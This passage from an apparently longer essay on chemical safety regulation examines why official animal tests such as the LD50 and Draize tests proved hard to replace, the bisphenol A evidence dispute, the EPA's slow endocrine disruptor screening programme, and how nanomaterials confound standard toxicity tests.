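Safety margins are a good answer where a test produces a dose. They are no help where it produces a category, because a regulator cannot divide "non-irritant" by 100. If a severe irritant gets that verdict, as happened in about a tenth of repeat tests, the label will simply be wrong.

A whole animal also absorbs a chemical, breaks it down and may recover from it, which a dish of cells cannot fully reproduce. Recovery is a strong argument for the Draize test, because the official definition of severe damage depends partly on whether the eye heals, and Prinsen and colleagues acknowledge that neither the chicken eye test nor any other alternative can measure this. But the Draize test uses rabbits, and the OECD's 1981 guideline described extrapolation from the rabbit test to people as "valid only to a limited degree". It said that the albino rabbit was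 usually more sensitive than people. A test that overestimates harm protects people, but it also labels some harmless products as harmful.

The best evidence for the cancer test comes from long experience with it. Melnick, Thayer and Bucher state in *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* that every known human carcinogen adequately studied in animals has caused cancer in them. This is good evidence that the test is sensitive, but it doesn't show how often the test gives false alarms. Of 559 chemicals tested in both rats and mice, 59% caused tumours in at least one of the two species. Gold, Slone and Ames argue that many of these results are due to the near-toxic doses, which kill cells and force the survivors to divide more often, giving mutations more chances to arise. Even after decades of use, it is hard to know how many of the positives are false, because finding out would require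 following exposed people for years.

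## Why is an official test hard to replace?

The Draize test and the two-year cancer test have survived decades of criticism. The LD50 test, which finds the dose of a chemical that kills half the animals given it, attracted as much criticism but eventually lost its official status. The OECD deleted its guideline for the test on 17 December 2002, ten years after adopting the first alternative. The delay was due partly to lock-in, where a method persists because switching is expensive or difficult, even when a better one exists, and partly to reasonable caution about the replacements.

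### How a drug assay became a chemical safety test

The LD50 began as a way to standardise drugs that manufacturers could not obtain in pure form. Researchers measured the strength of such drugs on animals and usually reported a "minimal lethal dose". Trevan (1927), in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, pointed out that this term could mean the dose that killed an occasional animal, half of them or all of them. For cocaine in mice, the dose that killed every animal was nearly four times the dose that killed only a few, and for dysentery toxin it was about 20 times. Trevan proposed that everyone report the dose that kills half of a large group, and abbreviated it to LD50.

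Measuring this dose precisely takes many animals. Trevan calculated that if researchers gave exactly the LD50 to groups of 30 mice, chance alone would make the number of deaths vary between about 7 and 23. That imprecision is a serious problem for someone setting the strength of a medicine, but it matters less to a regulator choosing a warning label, because each label covers a wide range of doses.

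Regulators nevertheless extended the LD50 test to other chemicals. In April 1981, Zbinden and Flury-Roversi reported in *Significance of the LD50-test for the toxicological evaluation of chemical substances* that practically all government guidelines on toxicity testing included it. They argued that the LD50 was not a biological constant, since it varied with the season and with the animals' strain, age and diet, and that smaller tests gave an approximate figure good enough for most purposes.

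On 12 May 1981, the OECD adopted both the Mutual Acceptance of Data decision and the LD50 test, as Test Guideline 401. Technicians gave rats a single dose by stomach tube and watched them for 14 days. The guideline called for five animals of each sex at each of three or more doses, so at least 30 animals. Laboratories typically used five or more doses, and so at least 50 animals, according to *The Revised Up-And-Down Procedure* (2000), a review by ICCVAM, the US committee that assesses new test methods. In February 1987 the OECD cut the minimum to 20, mainly by testing one sex and using a single group of the other as a check.

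### What the alternatives changed

The OECD adopted three alternatives in the 1990s. In the fixed dose procedure, technicians give small groups of animals one of a few set doses and look for clear signs of poisoning instead of waiting for deaths. In the acute toxic class method, they use the same doses but count deaths. In the up-and-down procedure, they dose one animal at a time. The next animal gets a higher dose if the last one survived and a lower dose if it died, so the doses converge on the LD50.

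OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001) gives estimates for the three methods as revised in 2000:

| Method | First adopted | Animals per test | Expected deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose procedure (Test Guideline 420) | July 1992 | 5–7 | 1 | A range containing the LD50 |
| Acute toxic class method (423) | March 1996 | 7 on average | 2–3 | A range containing the LD50 |
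| Up-and-down procedure (425) | October 1998 | 6–9 on average | 2–3 | A single figure with a confidence interval |

All three therefore used less than half as many animals as the 1987 version of the old test. But the first two no longer produced the number the old test was named after, and some regulators still wanted that number.

### Why deletion took ten years

Experts met in Rome in 1998 to establish what data each country needed, and again near Washington in March 1999. They found serious faults in the up-and-down procedure, which the OECD had adopted five months earlier. ICCVAM reports that in computer simulations its estimates were biased towards the starting dose when deaths rose only gradually with dose. It could also use many animals if the starting dose was badly chosen. For example, a laboratory that started at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) and raised the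 dose by a factor of 1.3 each time would need 12 animals to get close to an LD50 of 1,878 mg/kg. With the revised version's factor of 3.2, it would need three.

In June 1999 the OECD's chemicals committees concluded that the alternatives could not meet every country's needs, though they added that Test Guideline 401 did not always do so either. They decided to revise all three alternatives before deleting the old test. OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) records that they then had to extend the timetable because of questions about mixtures and "possible legal aspects". The experts reached full agreement in Paris in August 2000, and in November the OECD announced that it would abolish the test. The Council, the OECD's governing body, did not formally adopt the revised methods until 17 December 2001, and it allowed one more year for laboratories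 and governments to get used to them.

The revisions of 1999 to 2001 mostly reflected reasonable caution, since they corrected real faults in a method about to become one of the main replacements. The OECD was also adapting the methods to a new international classification system. According to OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001), that system's cut-offs differed from those in the 1992 version of the fixed dose procedure.

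The earlier delay is harder to defend. Researchers first described the up-and-down procedure in 1985, and three validation studies had compared it with the LD50 test by 1991, but the OECD did not adopt it until 1998. The experts identified the procedure's faults only in 1999, when they were seriously planning to depend on it, so the seven-year wait had not exposed them. From 1992, regulators who needed only a hazard category could use the fixed dose procedure. The OECD could have limited the LD50 test to the remaining uses then, instead of keeping it available for everything until 2002.

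One of the demands behind the revision also turned out to be dispensable. Some regulators wanted to know the slope, meaning how steeply deaths rise with dose, because two chemicals with the same LD50 can differ greatly in how many animals they kill at lower doses. ICCVAM warned in 2000 that deleting the old test would leave agencies with no method for measuring the slope, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designed an extra procedure to measure it. But EPA's *Up-and-Down Procedure Methodology* acknowledges that the final up-and-down guideline provides no information on the slope, and the OECD deleted the old test, Test Guideline 401, anyway.

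### What held the old test in place

Companies had a reason to stay with the official method because its data were guaranteed acceptance, while any country could refuse results from an unofficial one. Procter & Gamble had switched to an up-and-down test by 1987 and reported using 61% fewer animals to test consumer products. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Trying to move away from animal testing* reported that companies still faced government demands for LD50 and Draize results, and that some foreign markets, including Japan, required the LD50.

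The guarantee no longer gave the old test an advantage once an alternative had its own guideline, so it explains the wait before 1992 better than the wait afterwards. The OECD also used the guarantee to end the test. Governments no longer had to accept a Test Guideline 401 study begun after the guideline's deletion date, so a company running one might have to pay for a second study by another method.

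A more lasting obstacle was that regulators had written their cut-offs in the unit of the old test, the LD50. The EPA requires child-resistant packaging for household pesticides with an oral LD50 of 1,500 mg/kg or less. The fixed doses in the first two alternatives include 300 and 2,000 mg/kg but nothing in between, so a result in that range does not show whether the product's LD50 is above or below 1,500. A cautious regulator can assume the lower end, as the EPA does when the up-and-down procedure gives only a range, but then some manufacturers have to use child-resistant packaging unnecessarily. The EPA also divides the LD50 by expected exposure to assess the risk to wild mammals, and some countries estimated the toxicity of mixtures from the LD50s of their ingredients.

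The LD50 remained in use as a unit after the original test was retired. The new international classification system is also based on LD50 values, and the fixed dose procedure, which avoids using death as its endpoint, has to convert signs of poisoning into an LD50 range. More recently, the EPA accepted a formula for calculating the toxicity of pesticide mixtures. The Physicians Committee, a group that campaigns against animal testing, says this followed more than a decade of advocacy.

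Comparability with old results was a weaker reason to keep the test, because a regulator can keep using old data without allowing new tests of the same kind. The EPA's pesticide office alone had received more than 15,000 acute oral toxicity studies, and Animal People's *PETA slams EDF testing deal with chemical makers* (1999) quotes a statement that the LD50 stayed allowable "because otherwise, existing LD50 data could not be taken into account". But the OECD continued to accept studies begun before the deletion date. *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) found 13,832 oral toxicity studies in the safety files companies had submitted under the EU's chemicals law. Three-quarters of the studies had used Test Guideline 401.

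Researchers also judged the new methods against the old test's results, as they had with the Draize test. They validated the up-and-down procedure on 25 chemicals by comparing its LD50s with those from the old test. On average, the two figures differed by a factor of 1.76, or 1.28 without one outlier, mercuric chloride. ICCVAM considered this acceptable because results from repeated LD50 tests on the same chemical could differ by a factor of two or three.

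Laboratory investment mattered less here than it might elsewhere, because technicians dose and observe the animals in the same way under all four guidelines. Laboratories needed little more than training and some free software. Independent reviewers did warn that the up-and-down procedure was slower, more complicated and more expensive per chemical. Although the procedure mainly benefited rats, these drawbacks fell on laboratories and their customers.

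Officials and companies also worried about the legal consequences of abandoning a familiar test. Gary Flamm, a toxicologist at the FDA, told The Christian Science Monitor that switching from a test with historical precedent made the person responsible "very vulnerable". A company facing a lawsuit over an injury would want to show that it had tested everything. In its handbook at the time, the FDA told companies that it did not recommend the LD50 test, then explained how to perform it. The agency later declared that it did not require the test, according to Pink Sheet's *LD[50] toxicity test*, a trade press report. The campaigners who had petitioned the agency wanted it to go further and state that the test was no longer acceptable. A company worried about lawsuits can easily keep using an optional test.

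Consensus decisions gave weight to the needs of a minority. Most OECD countries could manage with a top dose of 2,000 mg/kg, but a few authorities wanted information up to 5,000 mg/kg, and all three revised guidelines allowed testing up to that dose. The need for consensus may also have slowed the adoption of a less cruel test for inhaled chemicals. NC3Rs, a British centre that promotes alternatives to animal testing, reports in *A new test guideline for refined acute inhalation studies* that all 35 OECD members supported the test, but only after the centre had led efforts for almost a decade.

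The history of drug testing suggests that legal uses of the test result mattered more than habit in keeping the test in use. The NC3Rs surveyed poison centres and consulted regulators, and found that neither doctors nor regulators used single-dose toxicity studies to assess drug overdoses. By its figures, the use of such studies in drug development fell from 86% in 2007 to zero in 2019. But for pesticides and industrial chemicals, packaging, labels and transport rules all depended on the result.

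Regulators had a good reason not to abandon animal tests entirely. In a validation study of 72 chemicals described by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, two tests on cultured cells put chemicals in the correct oral toxicity category only 31% and 29% of the time. The reviewers thought the cell tests might still help laboratories choose a starting dose for an animal test.

### Do increasing returns explain it?

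Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, used a model to show how an inferior technology can persist when each technology improves as more people adopt it. A small early lead, perhaps due to chance, can grow until everyone uses the same technology, even if another would have been better in the long run. Ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to reverse this.

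The LD50 fits part of the model. Each new result made the next one more useful, because regulators had more results to compare it with, and each country that required the test gave exporters another reason to use it. No company or country had much to gain by abandoning the test first. But the test became standard because governments wrote it into their rules, not through separate choices in a market, and by acting together governments could also switch everyone at once. When they did, one year was enough for the transition. The model therefore helps explain why companies did not move on their own. The OECD itself was slow more because of the legal cut-offs and the need for agreement.

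### Bisphenol A and the studies outside the guidelines

Official tests can also crowd out evidence from research that doesn't follow a guideline. Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, weakly imitates oestrogen. In 2006 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) took a dose that had caused no observed harm in large rodent studies, 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and divided it by 100 to set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram. Meanwhile, university researchers had published many experiments reporting changes in the prostate, mammary gland and brain of rodents at doses near or below that limit.

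*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (Myers et al., 2009) accused EFSA and the FDA of relying on a few industry-funded studies and setting aside most of the academic work. The favoured studies complied with Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on matters such as record-keeping, equipment and audits. Regulators introduced these rules after discovering fraud at commercial laboratories in the 1970s. The rules make it easier to check what a laboratory did, but they do not establish that an experiment could have detected the effect in question.

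Myers and colleagues thought that two of the main studies could not reliably detect a small effect of BPA, however good their records were. One used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. In the other, the untreated mice had such heavy prostates that the technicians might have weighed some surrounding tissue as well.

Rochelle Tyl, the toxicologist who had led both studies, defended them in the same journal later that year, and regulators made many of the same points. The guideline studies used large groups of animals and several doses, given by mouth. Many academic experiments used few animals and only one or two doses, and some injected the BPA, bypassing the gut and liver, which inactivate most of a swallowed dose. Other laboratories had failed to reproduce some of the findings. It was also unclear whether a small change in a tissue would harm the animal.

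Those are good reasons to be cautious about particular studies, but they do not justify excluding every study that did not comply with the quality rules. An academic experiment can have large groups and oral doses, and a compliant one can use an insensitive animal. In 2008, the FDA's outside advisers criticised the agency for excluding so many academic studies from its draft assessment.

### CLARITY-BPA

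In 2012 US agencies began CLARITY-BPA, a joint programme that combined a guideline-compliant study of bisphenol A (BPA) with university research on the same animals. In the two-year guideline study, FDA scientists gave rats one of five daily doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram. Dosing began in the womb and stopped at weaning for some animals, but continued for up to two years for others. Further groups received a synthetic oestrogen to check that the rats could respond to oestrogen. More than a dozen university teams examined animals or tissue from the experiment with their own methods. They worked with coded samples and had to submit their raw data before learning which animals had received BPA.

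The government study, published in 2018, found few differences between treated and untreated rats at the lower doses. One was an increase in mammary tumours at the lowest dose, among females that had stopped receiving BPA at weaning. The FDA scientists doubted that BPA was the cause, because the tumours did not become more common at higher doses. Several of the academic teams also reported effects at the lowest dose, including changes in the prostate and brain. They argued that hormones can have stronger effects at low doses than at high ones, so an effect could be real even if it did not increase steadily with dose.

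The shared design did not settle the dispute because the two sides still disagreed about what would count as evidence of harm. Critics also objected that the FDA had again used a relatively insensitive rat strain, and that dosing by stomach tube causes stress that can affect hormones. In an earlier study at the same facility, researchers had found BPA in the blood of untreated rats at levels similar to the lowest-dose group's. If that happened again, comparisons with the control group could miss effects at low doses. The FDA had reason to want a consistent pattern, because a programme that measures many outcomes at five doses will produce some differences by chance.

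European and American regulators have since moved further apart. The FDA said in 2018 that the results supported its view that authorised uses of BPA were safe. It had earlier ended approval for baby bottles and infant formula packaging on the grounds that manufacturers had abandoned those uses. In 2022 it agreed to review a petition for much stricter limits. In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable intake to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, 250,000 times lower than the 2006 figure, largely because of an academic study of immune cells in mice. The EU then banned BPA in most materials that touch food from January 2025, with transition periods until 2028 for some uses.

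The early preference for guideline studies was a form of lock-in, because regulators trusted the official format more than its ability to detect harm justified. But lock-in does not explain all of the present disagreement. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment also considered the academic evidence and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's, partly because it doubted that the change in the mice's immune cells was harmful.

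## What happened when the law waited for validated tests?

In the Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996, Congress ordered the EPA to screen pesticides for interference with hormones, using "appropriate validated test systems and other scientifically relevant information". The EPA had two years to develop a screening programme and three to put it into operation, but no validated tests existed. It did not order its first tests until October 2009. By 2021 it had screened 52 chemicals, equal to about 4% of the number of registered pesticides (1,315), according to *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021), a report by the agency's independent inspector general.

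### From the law to the first test orders

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that imitate, block or otherwise interfere with hormones. In October 1996 the EPA set up an advisory committee of scientists and representatives of industry, government, and health and environmental groups. The law required screening only for oestrogen-like effects in people. In 1998 the committee recommended that screening also cover male hormones, thyroid hormones and effects on wildlife, and that it include industrial chemicals and pollutants as well as pesticides. It estimated that there were 87,000 chemicals to consider. The EPA later listed about 10,000.

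The committee also proposed two tiers of tests. Tier 1 is a set of screens for chemicals that could interact with a hormone system. Tier 2 is a set of longer animal studies that establish whether a chemical does harm, and at what dose. The committee wanted Tier 1 to miss as few chemicals as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, because Tier 2 could correct those. The EPA adopted this design in 1998 as the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program.

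The EPA said in its *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Report to Congress* (2000) that it expected to finish validating the Tier 1 tests by 2003 and the Tier 2 tests by 2005. It also maintained that it had begun implementing the programme by the August 1999 deadline, although the work consisted of setting priorities and validating tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, disagreed and sued. In a January 2001 settlement, the EPA promised its "best efforts" to meet new dates. The inspector general's report *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011) compared those dates with the actual ones.

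| Step | Date in the settlement | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Draft list of the first chemicals | December 2002 | June 2007 |
| Validation of Tier 1 tests complete | December 2003 | October 2009 |
| Start of Tier 1 testing | December 2003 | October 2009 |
| Start of Tier 2 testing | December 2004 | Not started by February 2011 |

Managers told the inspector general that the late list had not slowed the programme, because screening could not begin until validation was complete. The EPA then sent companies 762 orders to test 67 chemicals (Cowles and Dix, 2015, *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*). Companies withdrew 15 of the chemicals from pesticide use, which left 52.

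### What the EPA meant by "validated"

The EPA's draft paper, *Validation of Screening and Testing Assays Proposed for the EDSP* (2007), adopted the OECD's definition of validation, under which a test is validated for a stated purpose. A Tier 1 test's purpose was only to identify chemicals that might interact with a hormone system. The EPA noted that showing a test could do this was easier than showing it could predict effects in a whole animal.

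The EPA was also adapting a process that other bodies had designed for cell tests meant to replace animal tests. Its own screens were not replacing anything, so it dropped the requirement to compare a new test's results with an older test's. It expected that using coded reference chemicals would be the biggest challenge for many of the tests, and it allowed a small, well-chosen set of them where a test's relevance was already clear.

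This left open how well Tier 1 results would predict Tier 2 results. The EPA wrote that "the real proof" of the screens would come from comparing the two, and promised to do so after testing the first 50 to 100 chemicals. But by early 2021 it had ordered Tier 2 studies of only two pesticides and was still waiting for the data. The EPA had put its screens into official use before it knew how well they predicted harm, even though the law required validation.

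### What took the time in one test

The slowest Tier 1 test measures whether a chemical binds to the oestrogen receptor. Technicians extract the receptor from rat uteruses and mix it with radioactive oestrogen and the test chemical. If the chemical binds, it displaces some of the radioactive oestrogen, and the technicians measure less radioactivity on the receptor.

The EPA first hoped to validate this test from published studies. An expert panel reviewed them and found no existing method detailed and standardised enough to count as validated. The panel advised the agency to concentrate on a version that uses genetically engineered receptor instead of animal tissue. The EPA started work on that version but also continued with the rat test, because it had already put so much time and effort into it, even before it became an official method.

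A study of the rat test in several laboratories began in August 2002, and the EPA expected to complete peer review by October 2004. In 2008 it was still explaining the delay to Congress in *Pesticide Licensing and Endocrine Disruptor Screening Activities*. Laboratories sometimes reported 750% binding, although the theoretical maximum is 100%. The reference chemical also occasionally behaved differently at the end of an experiment than at the start. Neither problem had a known cause, and the second was hard to trace because it was intermittent. Researchers working on the genetically engineered version of the test had found that their supplier's radioactive hormone broke down quickly, so the EPA began checking for the same fault in the rat test.

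Laboratories also had equipment failures and problems with contracts. The test was ready in April 2009, four and a half years late. The EPA had postponed the completion date in nine of its 11 progress reports to the Natural Resources Defense Council, never by more than a year at a time. Managers had originally allowed at most one year for preliminary work on the tests and another for validation.

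### The first results and the move to computer models

The EPA published its conclusions on the 52 chemicals in June 2015. It recommended Tier 2 studies for 18 of them, including wildlife studies for 17. In the same month it released oestrogen receptor results for more than 1,800 chemicals, obtained with automated cell tests and a computer model. *Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model* (Browne, 2015) describes how the model combines 18 cell tests to distinguish real activity from interference with a test or general poisoning of the cells. The receptor results covered only one part of what Tier 1 examines, but they showed how much faster the newer methods were. The EPA had considered automated screening in 2000 and found it unready for routine use.

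The agency had also published a second list, of 109 chemicals, in June 2013. Congress had told it to issue 25 test orders a year from that list, but by 2021 it had issued none.

In October 2023 the EPA announced a plan to rebuild the programme, starting with human health and 403 conventional pesticides. It already had adequate data on oestrogen and male hormones for 86 of them, mainly from newer reproduction studies in animals. In its *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Update* (2023), it divided the other 317 into three groups. The 30 in the first group had shown activity in the computer models, 126 had not been run through them, and 161 had shown no activity.

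A second lawsuit, by farmworker and environmental health groups, ended in a December 2024 settlement in which the EPA agreed to finish assessing 86 pesticides within ten years, according to Center for Food Safety's *EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine-Disrupting Harms of Pesticides*. In autumn 2024 the agency had demanded data on 24 chemicals from the first group, according to its announcement of the settlement (EPA, 2025). Progress on the other two groups has been slow. *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals*, an EPA web page, lists one demand for data by 31 March 2026, for the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. The EPA had also decided it had enough data on three of the pesticides and exempted two. It plans to consider most of the rest during their routine reviews.

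### The case against the EPA

In *Failure to Launch*, Maffini and Vandenberg (2022) argue that the EPA failed to carry out the law. They point out that the agency missed every deadline in the 2001 settlement and that the programme had not identified any pesticide as an endocrine disruptor. They blame poor planning and misplaced expectations about the tests.

The inspector general's reports support much of this. In 2011 the programme had no management plan and no final criteria for interpreting Tier 1 results. The EPA then wrote both but published no new plan after 2014. A staff member told the inspector general that previous leaders had instructed them to treat the programme as if it no longer had a budget, even though Congress had funded it.

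The inspector general also found that officials had changed their evaluation method after seeing the data. They applied the new method, which had not gone through outside review, to the 17 chemicals that needed wildlife studies but not to the 35 that did not. They concluded in a draft that none of the 17 needed the studies after all. The inspector general warned that this could look biased. In 2023 the EPA again recommended further testing for 17 chemicals.

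The public had some protection during the wait, because pesticides also go through ordinary safety reviews. Of the 1,095 pesticides the EPA reviewed between August 1999 and September 2009, it regulated 79 based on hormone-related effects, without using the screening programme. But the EPA had told Congress in 2000 that conventional toxicity tests might not reveal whether a chemical interacts with the hormone system.

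### Money, priorities and lawsuits

Lack of money does not explain the delay well. The programme received $86.6 million between the 1999 and 2009 financial years, and later about $7.5 million a year. For 2017, the White House proposed $4.3 million and Congress provided $7.5 million, according to Environmental Protection Network's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (2019), a briefing by former EPA staff. In 2021 the programme had about four full-time staff, although its budget could have supported at least seven.

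Priorities explain more of the delay. In its 2025 account, the EPA blamed a lack of fast, affordable tests, repeated White House proposals to eliminate the programme's budget, and minimal support from leaders under the first Trump administration. Staff also gave the inspector general accounts consistent with weak support from leaders in that period. But the agency had completed its second list more than three years before that administration took office, and it issued no orders in those years either. It was already moving to computer models, partly because the original tests had taken so much time and money and used so many animals.

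The lawsuits seem to have pushed the EPA forward more than they held it back, but the first settlement's "best efforts" wording gave the agency plenty of room to postpone. Manufacturers complained that publishing the list of chemicals early would deter customers, and the EPA delayed the list in response, even though the agency considered their concern scientifically unfounded.

### How much of the delay did the validation requirement cause?

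Of the nearly 30 years since Congress passed the law, validation can explain at most the 11 or so between August 1998, when the EPA announced its design, and October 2009. The agency would have needed some of that time to develop working tests even if the law had not required validation, because nobody could have based a sensible decision on a reading of 750% binding.

The EPA chose to include male hormones, thyroid hormones and wildlife, which greatly increased the number of tests to validate. It also waited for the whole set of 11 tests, although nine had been through validation and peer review by the time of its 2008 report. It had a scientific reason to wait, since the strengths of one test were supposed to make up for the weaknesses of another. But the 2001 settlement had envisaged starting with "certain" Tier 1 tests.

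The agency could also have used the "other scientifically relevant information" that the law allowed earlier than it did. By 2007 it had some hormone-related data from ordinary safety studies on an estimated 500 pesticides. Companies had already tested 48 of these in the two-generation rat study that the EPA planned to use in Tier 2, nearly as many chemicals as the agency would eventually screen in Tier 1.

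The requirement for validated tests explains little of the delay after October 2009. The EPA had the validated tests it needed for its second list of chemicals but did not order companies to use them. Validation of the wildlife studies for Tier 2 was years late, but the agency published guidelines for three of them in August 2015, only two months after it decided which chemicals needed further testing. By 2021 it still had not ordered any wildlife studies.

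There was an indirect effect, because the EPA saw how expensive the first set of methods was to use and preferred to wait for faster ones. Maffini and Vandenberg object that the faster methods had not been validated either. The EPA considers some of them validated, and in January 2023 it named two that companies could use in place of existing tests.

### What the wait bought

By 2009 the EPA had 11 tests with public procedures and knew more about how they could go wrong. Other countries benefited too, because the agency developed several of the tests with the OECD. In one, technicians give a chemical to rats and weigh the uterus, which grows in response to oestrogen. Kanno (2001) reported that laboratories could reproduce the results with a strong synthetic oestrogen, and the OECD then tried weaker ones. EPA scientists also led the coordination of a similar test for male hormones. Both tests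 later became OECD guidelines, so member countries have to accept data from them.

The EPA also ran the peer review for two binding tests that use genetically engineered human receptors, according to the OECD's *Annex 3 of the Integrated Summary Report* (2015). The expert panel had recommended this kind of test before the EPA began its long study of the rat version.

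## What happened when existing chemical tests were applied to nanomaterials?

Regulators applied existing chemical tests to nanomaterials straight away and amended the tests as problems appeared, whereas the EPA validated its hormone screens before using them. Nanomaterials consist of particles about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and manufacturers use them in products such as paints, cosmetics and batteries. In 2013 the OECD's Council recommended that governments regulate nanomaterials under existing chemicals laws and test them with existing guidelines, adapted where necessary. All 38 member countries and three others now adhere to this policy, according to the OECD (2025).

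### Why small particles upset the tests

A dissolved chemical spreads evenly through a liquid, so the concentration a technician adds is close to the one that reaches a cell or a fish. Nanoparticles, however, clump together and sink. A small sphere's sinking speed is proportional to the square of its diameter and to the difference between its density and the liquid's. A single titanium dioxide particle 25 nanometres across sinks about 0.1 millimetres a day in water. A clump 500 nanometres across is 20 times as wide, so it would sink 400 times as fast if it were solid. If half the clump is water, it sinks 200 times as fast, or about 2 centimetres a day.

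Cells in a laboratory dish usually lie under a few millimetres of liquid. Within a day, nearly all the material in the clumps would sink onto the cells, while single particles would reach them mostly by random drifting. Two laboratories could therefore add the same weight of the same powder but expose their cells to different doses, only because one had stirred it more thoroughly. In a test on swimming animals, clumping can instead reduce exposure, because material that has sunk to the bottom no longer reaches them. The test may then show no harm because the animals had little exposure.

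Weight may also be the wrong measure of dose. Grinding particles 2 micrometres wide down to 20 nanometres gives the same weight of material 100 times the surface area and a million times as many particles. When the harm comes from reactions at the surface, two samples with the same concentration in milligrams per litre can have very different effects. For silver particles, the amount that dissolves may matter more than surface area, because they are thought to harm aquatic life mainly by releasing silver ions.

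Some tests are meaningless for particles. To predict whether a chemical will build up in body fat, laboratories shake it with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and measure how much ends up in each. The ratio is meaningful only if the chemical settles into a stable balance between the two liquids, which particles do not do. Rasmussen, Rauscher and colleagues (2018), in *Physico-chemical properties of manufactured nanomaterials*, call the ratio undefined for particles.

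The standard recipe for growing algae in toxicity tests includes EDTA, a substance that binds metals. According to an OECD status review (2017), EDTA can interfere with metal nanomaterials. The review cites a proposal for a recipe without it.

### Carbon nanotubes and the MTT assay

Particles can also interfere with the chemistry that produces a test's reading. Many laboratories use the MTT assay to measure how many cells survive exposure to a substance. Technicians add a yellow dye, MTT, which living cells turn into purple formazan crystals. They then dissolve the crystals and measure how much light the liquid absorbs, which is lower when there are fewer living cells.

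Wörle-Knirsch, Pulskamp and Krug (2006), in *Oops they did it again! Carbon nanotubes hoax scientists in viability assays*, examined single-walled carbon nanotubes, hollow cylinders with walls one atom thick. In human lung cells, the MTT assay showed a toxic effect of almost 60%, according to *Carbon Nanotubes Interference with Luminescence-Based Assays*. The researchers then tried WST-1, which relies on the same reaction but produces a dye that dissolves in water, and it showed almost no effect. Three further tests also showed almost no effect. They checked for an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells, a loss of voltage in the cells' mitochondria, and a marker on the surface of dying cells.

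An electron microscope showed that formazan crystals had covered the nanotubes treated with MTT and clumped them together. Mgrdichian (2006) reports that neither heat nor several attempts to dissolve the crystals removed them. The cells had made the purple compound, but much of it never reached the liquid the technicians measured, so the test counted living cells as dead. A ring trial would probably have missed this, because the nanotubes would have captured the dye in every laboratory.

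Later work showed that the WST-1 assay was a weaker check than it had seemed. *Save Your Tears for the Toxicity Assays*, published in 2025, tested six dyes of this family and found that nanotubes interfered with all of them at high concentrations. A sample with 5 milligrams of nanotubes per millilitre would look toxic within the usual three hours. The 2006 conclusion also rests on the voltage and surface-marker tests, which use different chemistry. The enzyme test uses a related dye, but more colour in that test means more damage, so nanotubes that removed the dye would make a harmful material look safe.

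Krug told Mgrdichian in 2006 that researchers should double-check whichever viability assay they chose, and called for standards for testing nanomaterials. Nearly two decades later, *Save Your Tears for the Toxicity Assays* describes MTT as the most widely used method for studying nanotube toxicity in cells. The international standard ISO 10993-5 includes the assay, which may reassure researchers who have not heard of the problem.

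### The 2009 review

The OECD set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006 and soon began to check whether its test guidelines applied to them. Its 2009 *Preliminary Review of OECD Test Guidelines for Their Applicability to Manufactured Nanomaterials* found many of the guidelines applicable, in some cases with conditions. Others were inadequate because laboratories could not yet reliably measure, dose, deliver or track the particles.

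The 2017 status review lists many of the verdicts. The experts had judged the Draize eye test applicable, as well as the tests for melting point, skin irritation and harm to reproduction over two generations. They wanted the 28-day rodent feeding study changed so that it could better detect harm. They considered the boiling point and viscosity tests either inapplicable or of no use.

By "applicable", the experts meant only that they judged a laboratory could sensibly carry out the procedure on particles. The OECD's programme for collecting evidence on that had started less than two years earlier. A test judged applicable also kept any faults it already had, such as those of the Draize test.

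The four weaknesses named in the review also affected tests on the "applicable" list. Any study that gives an animal or a cell a measured dose depends on knowing how much of the material reached it.

### Testing eleven materials

The OECD launched its testing programme in November 2007. Countries and industry bodies volunteered as sponsors of particular materials and had to plan tests for more than 50 properties and effects, from particle size to toxicity in mammals. The original list of 14 materials shrank to 11:

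- the metals gold and silver
- the oxides of titanium, silicon, cerium and zinc
- three forms of carbon: single-walled nanotubes, multi-walled nanotubes and the football-shaped molecules called fullerenes
- nanoclays
- dendrimers, which are branching synthetic molecules

Seventeen countries and almost 100 organisations took part, according to the OECD (2015). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre set up a store of samples so that different laboratories could test the same material. In June 2015 the OECD published the results of more than 780 studies and announced that its guidelines were suitable for nanomaterials in most cases, though some needed adapting.

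Hansen, Hjorth and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Analysis of the Environmental Dossiers from the OECD Sponsorship Programme*, concluded that the data did not support that announcement. They examined the studies of physical properties, behaviour in the environment and harm to wildlife. Most laboratories had applied the guidelines without modification and reported little or nothing about how well the guidelines worked. The OECD may have taken this to mean that there were no problems. Few studies covered any one effect, and without comparable tests in several laboratories, no one could check whether results were reproducible.

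It was often unclear what the animals had been exposed to. Laboratories examined the particles in the test water in a third of the silver studies and about a quarter of the zinc oxide studies. Only 19% of the silver studies looked at ion release. For single-walled nanotubes, the dossier gave physical measurements of two products but toxicity results for several others.

Hansen and colleagues also found that only 44% of the studies had one of the top two scores on a scale that European regulators use to rate reliability. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the others had no score at all. Studies proposing changes to a guideline generally had a low score or none, which is more telling. The scale favours studies that follow an accepted guideline, so it is a poor way to judge whether the guideline itself is good.

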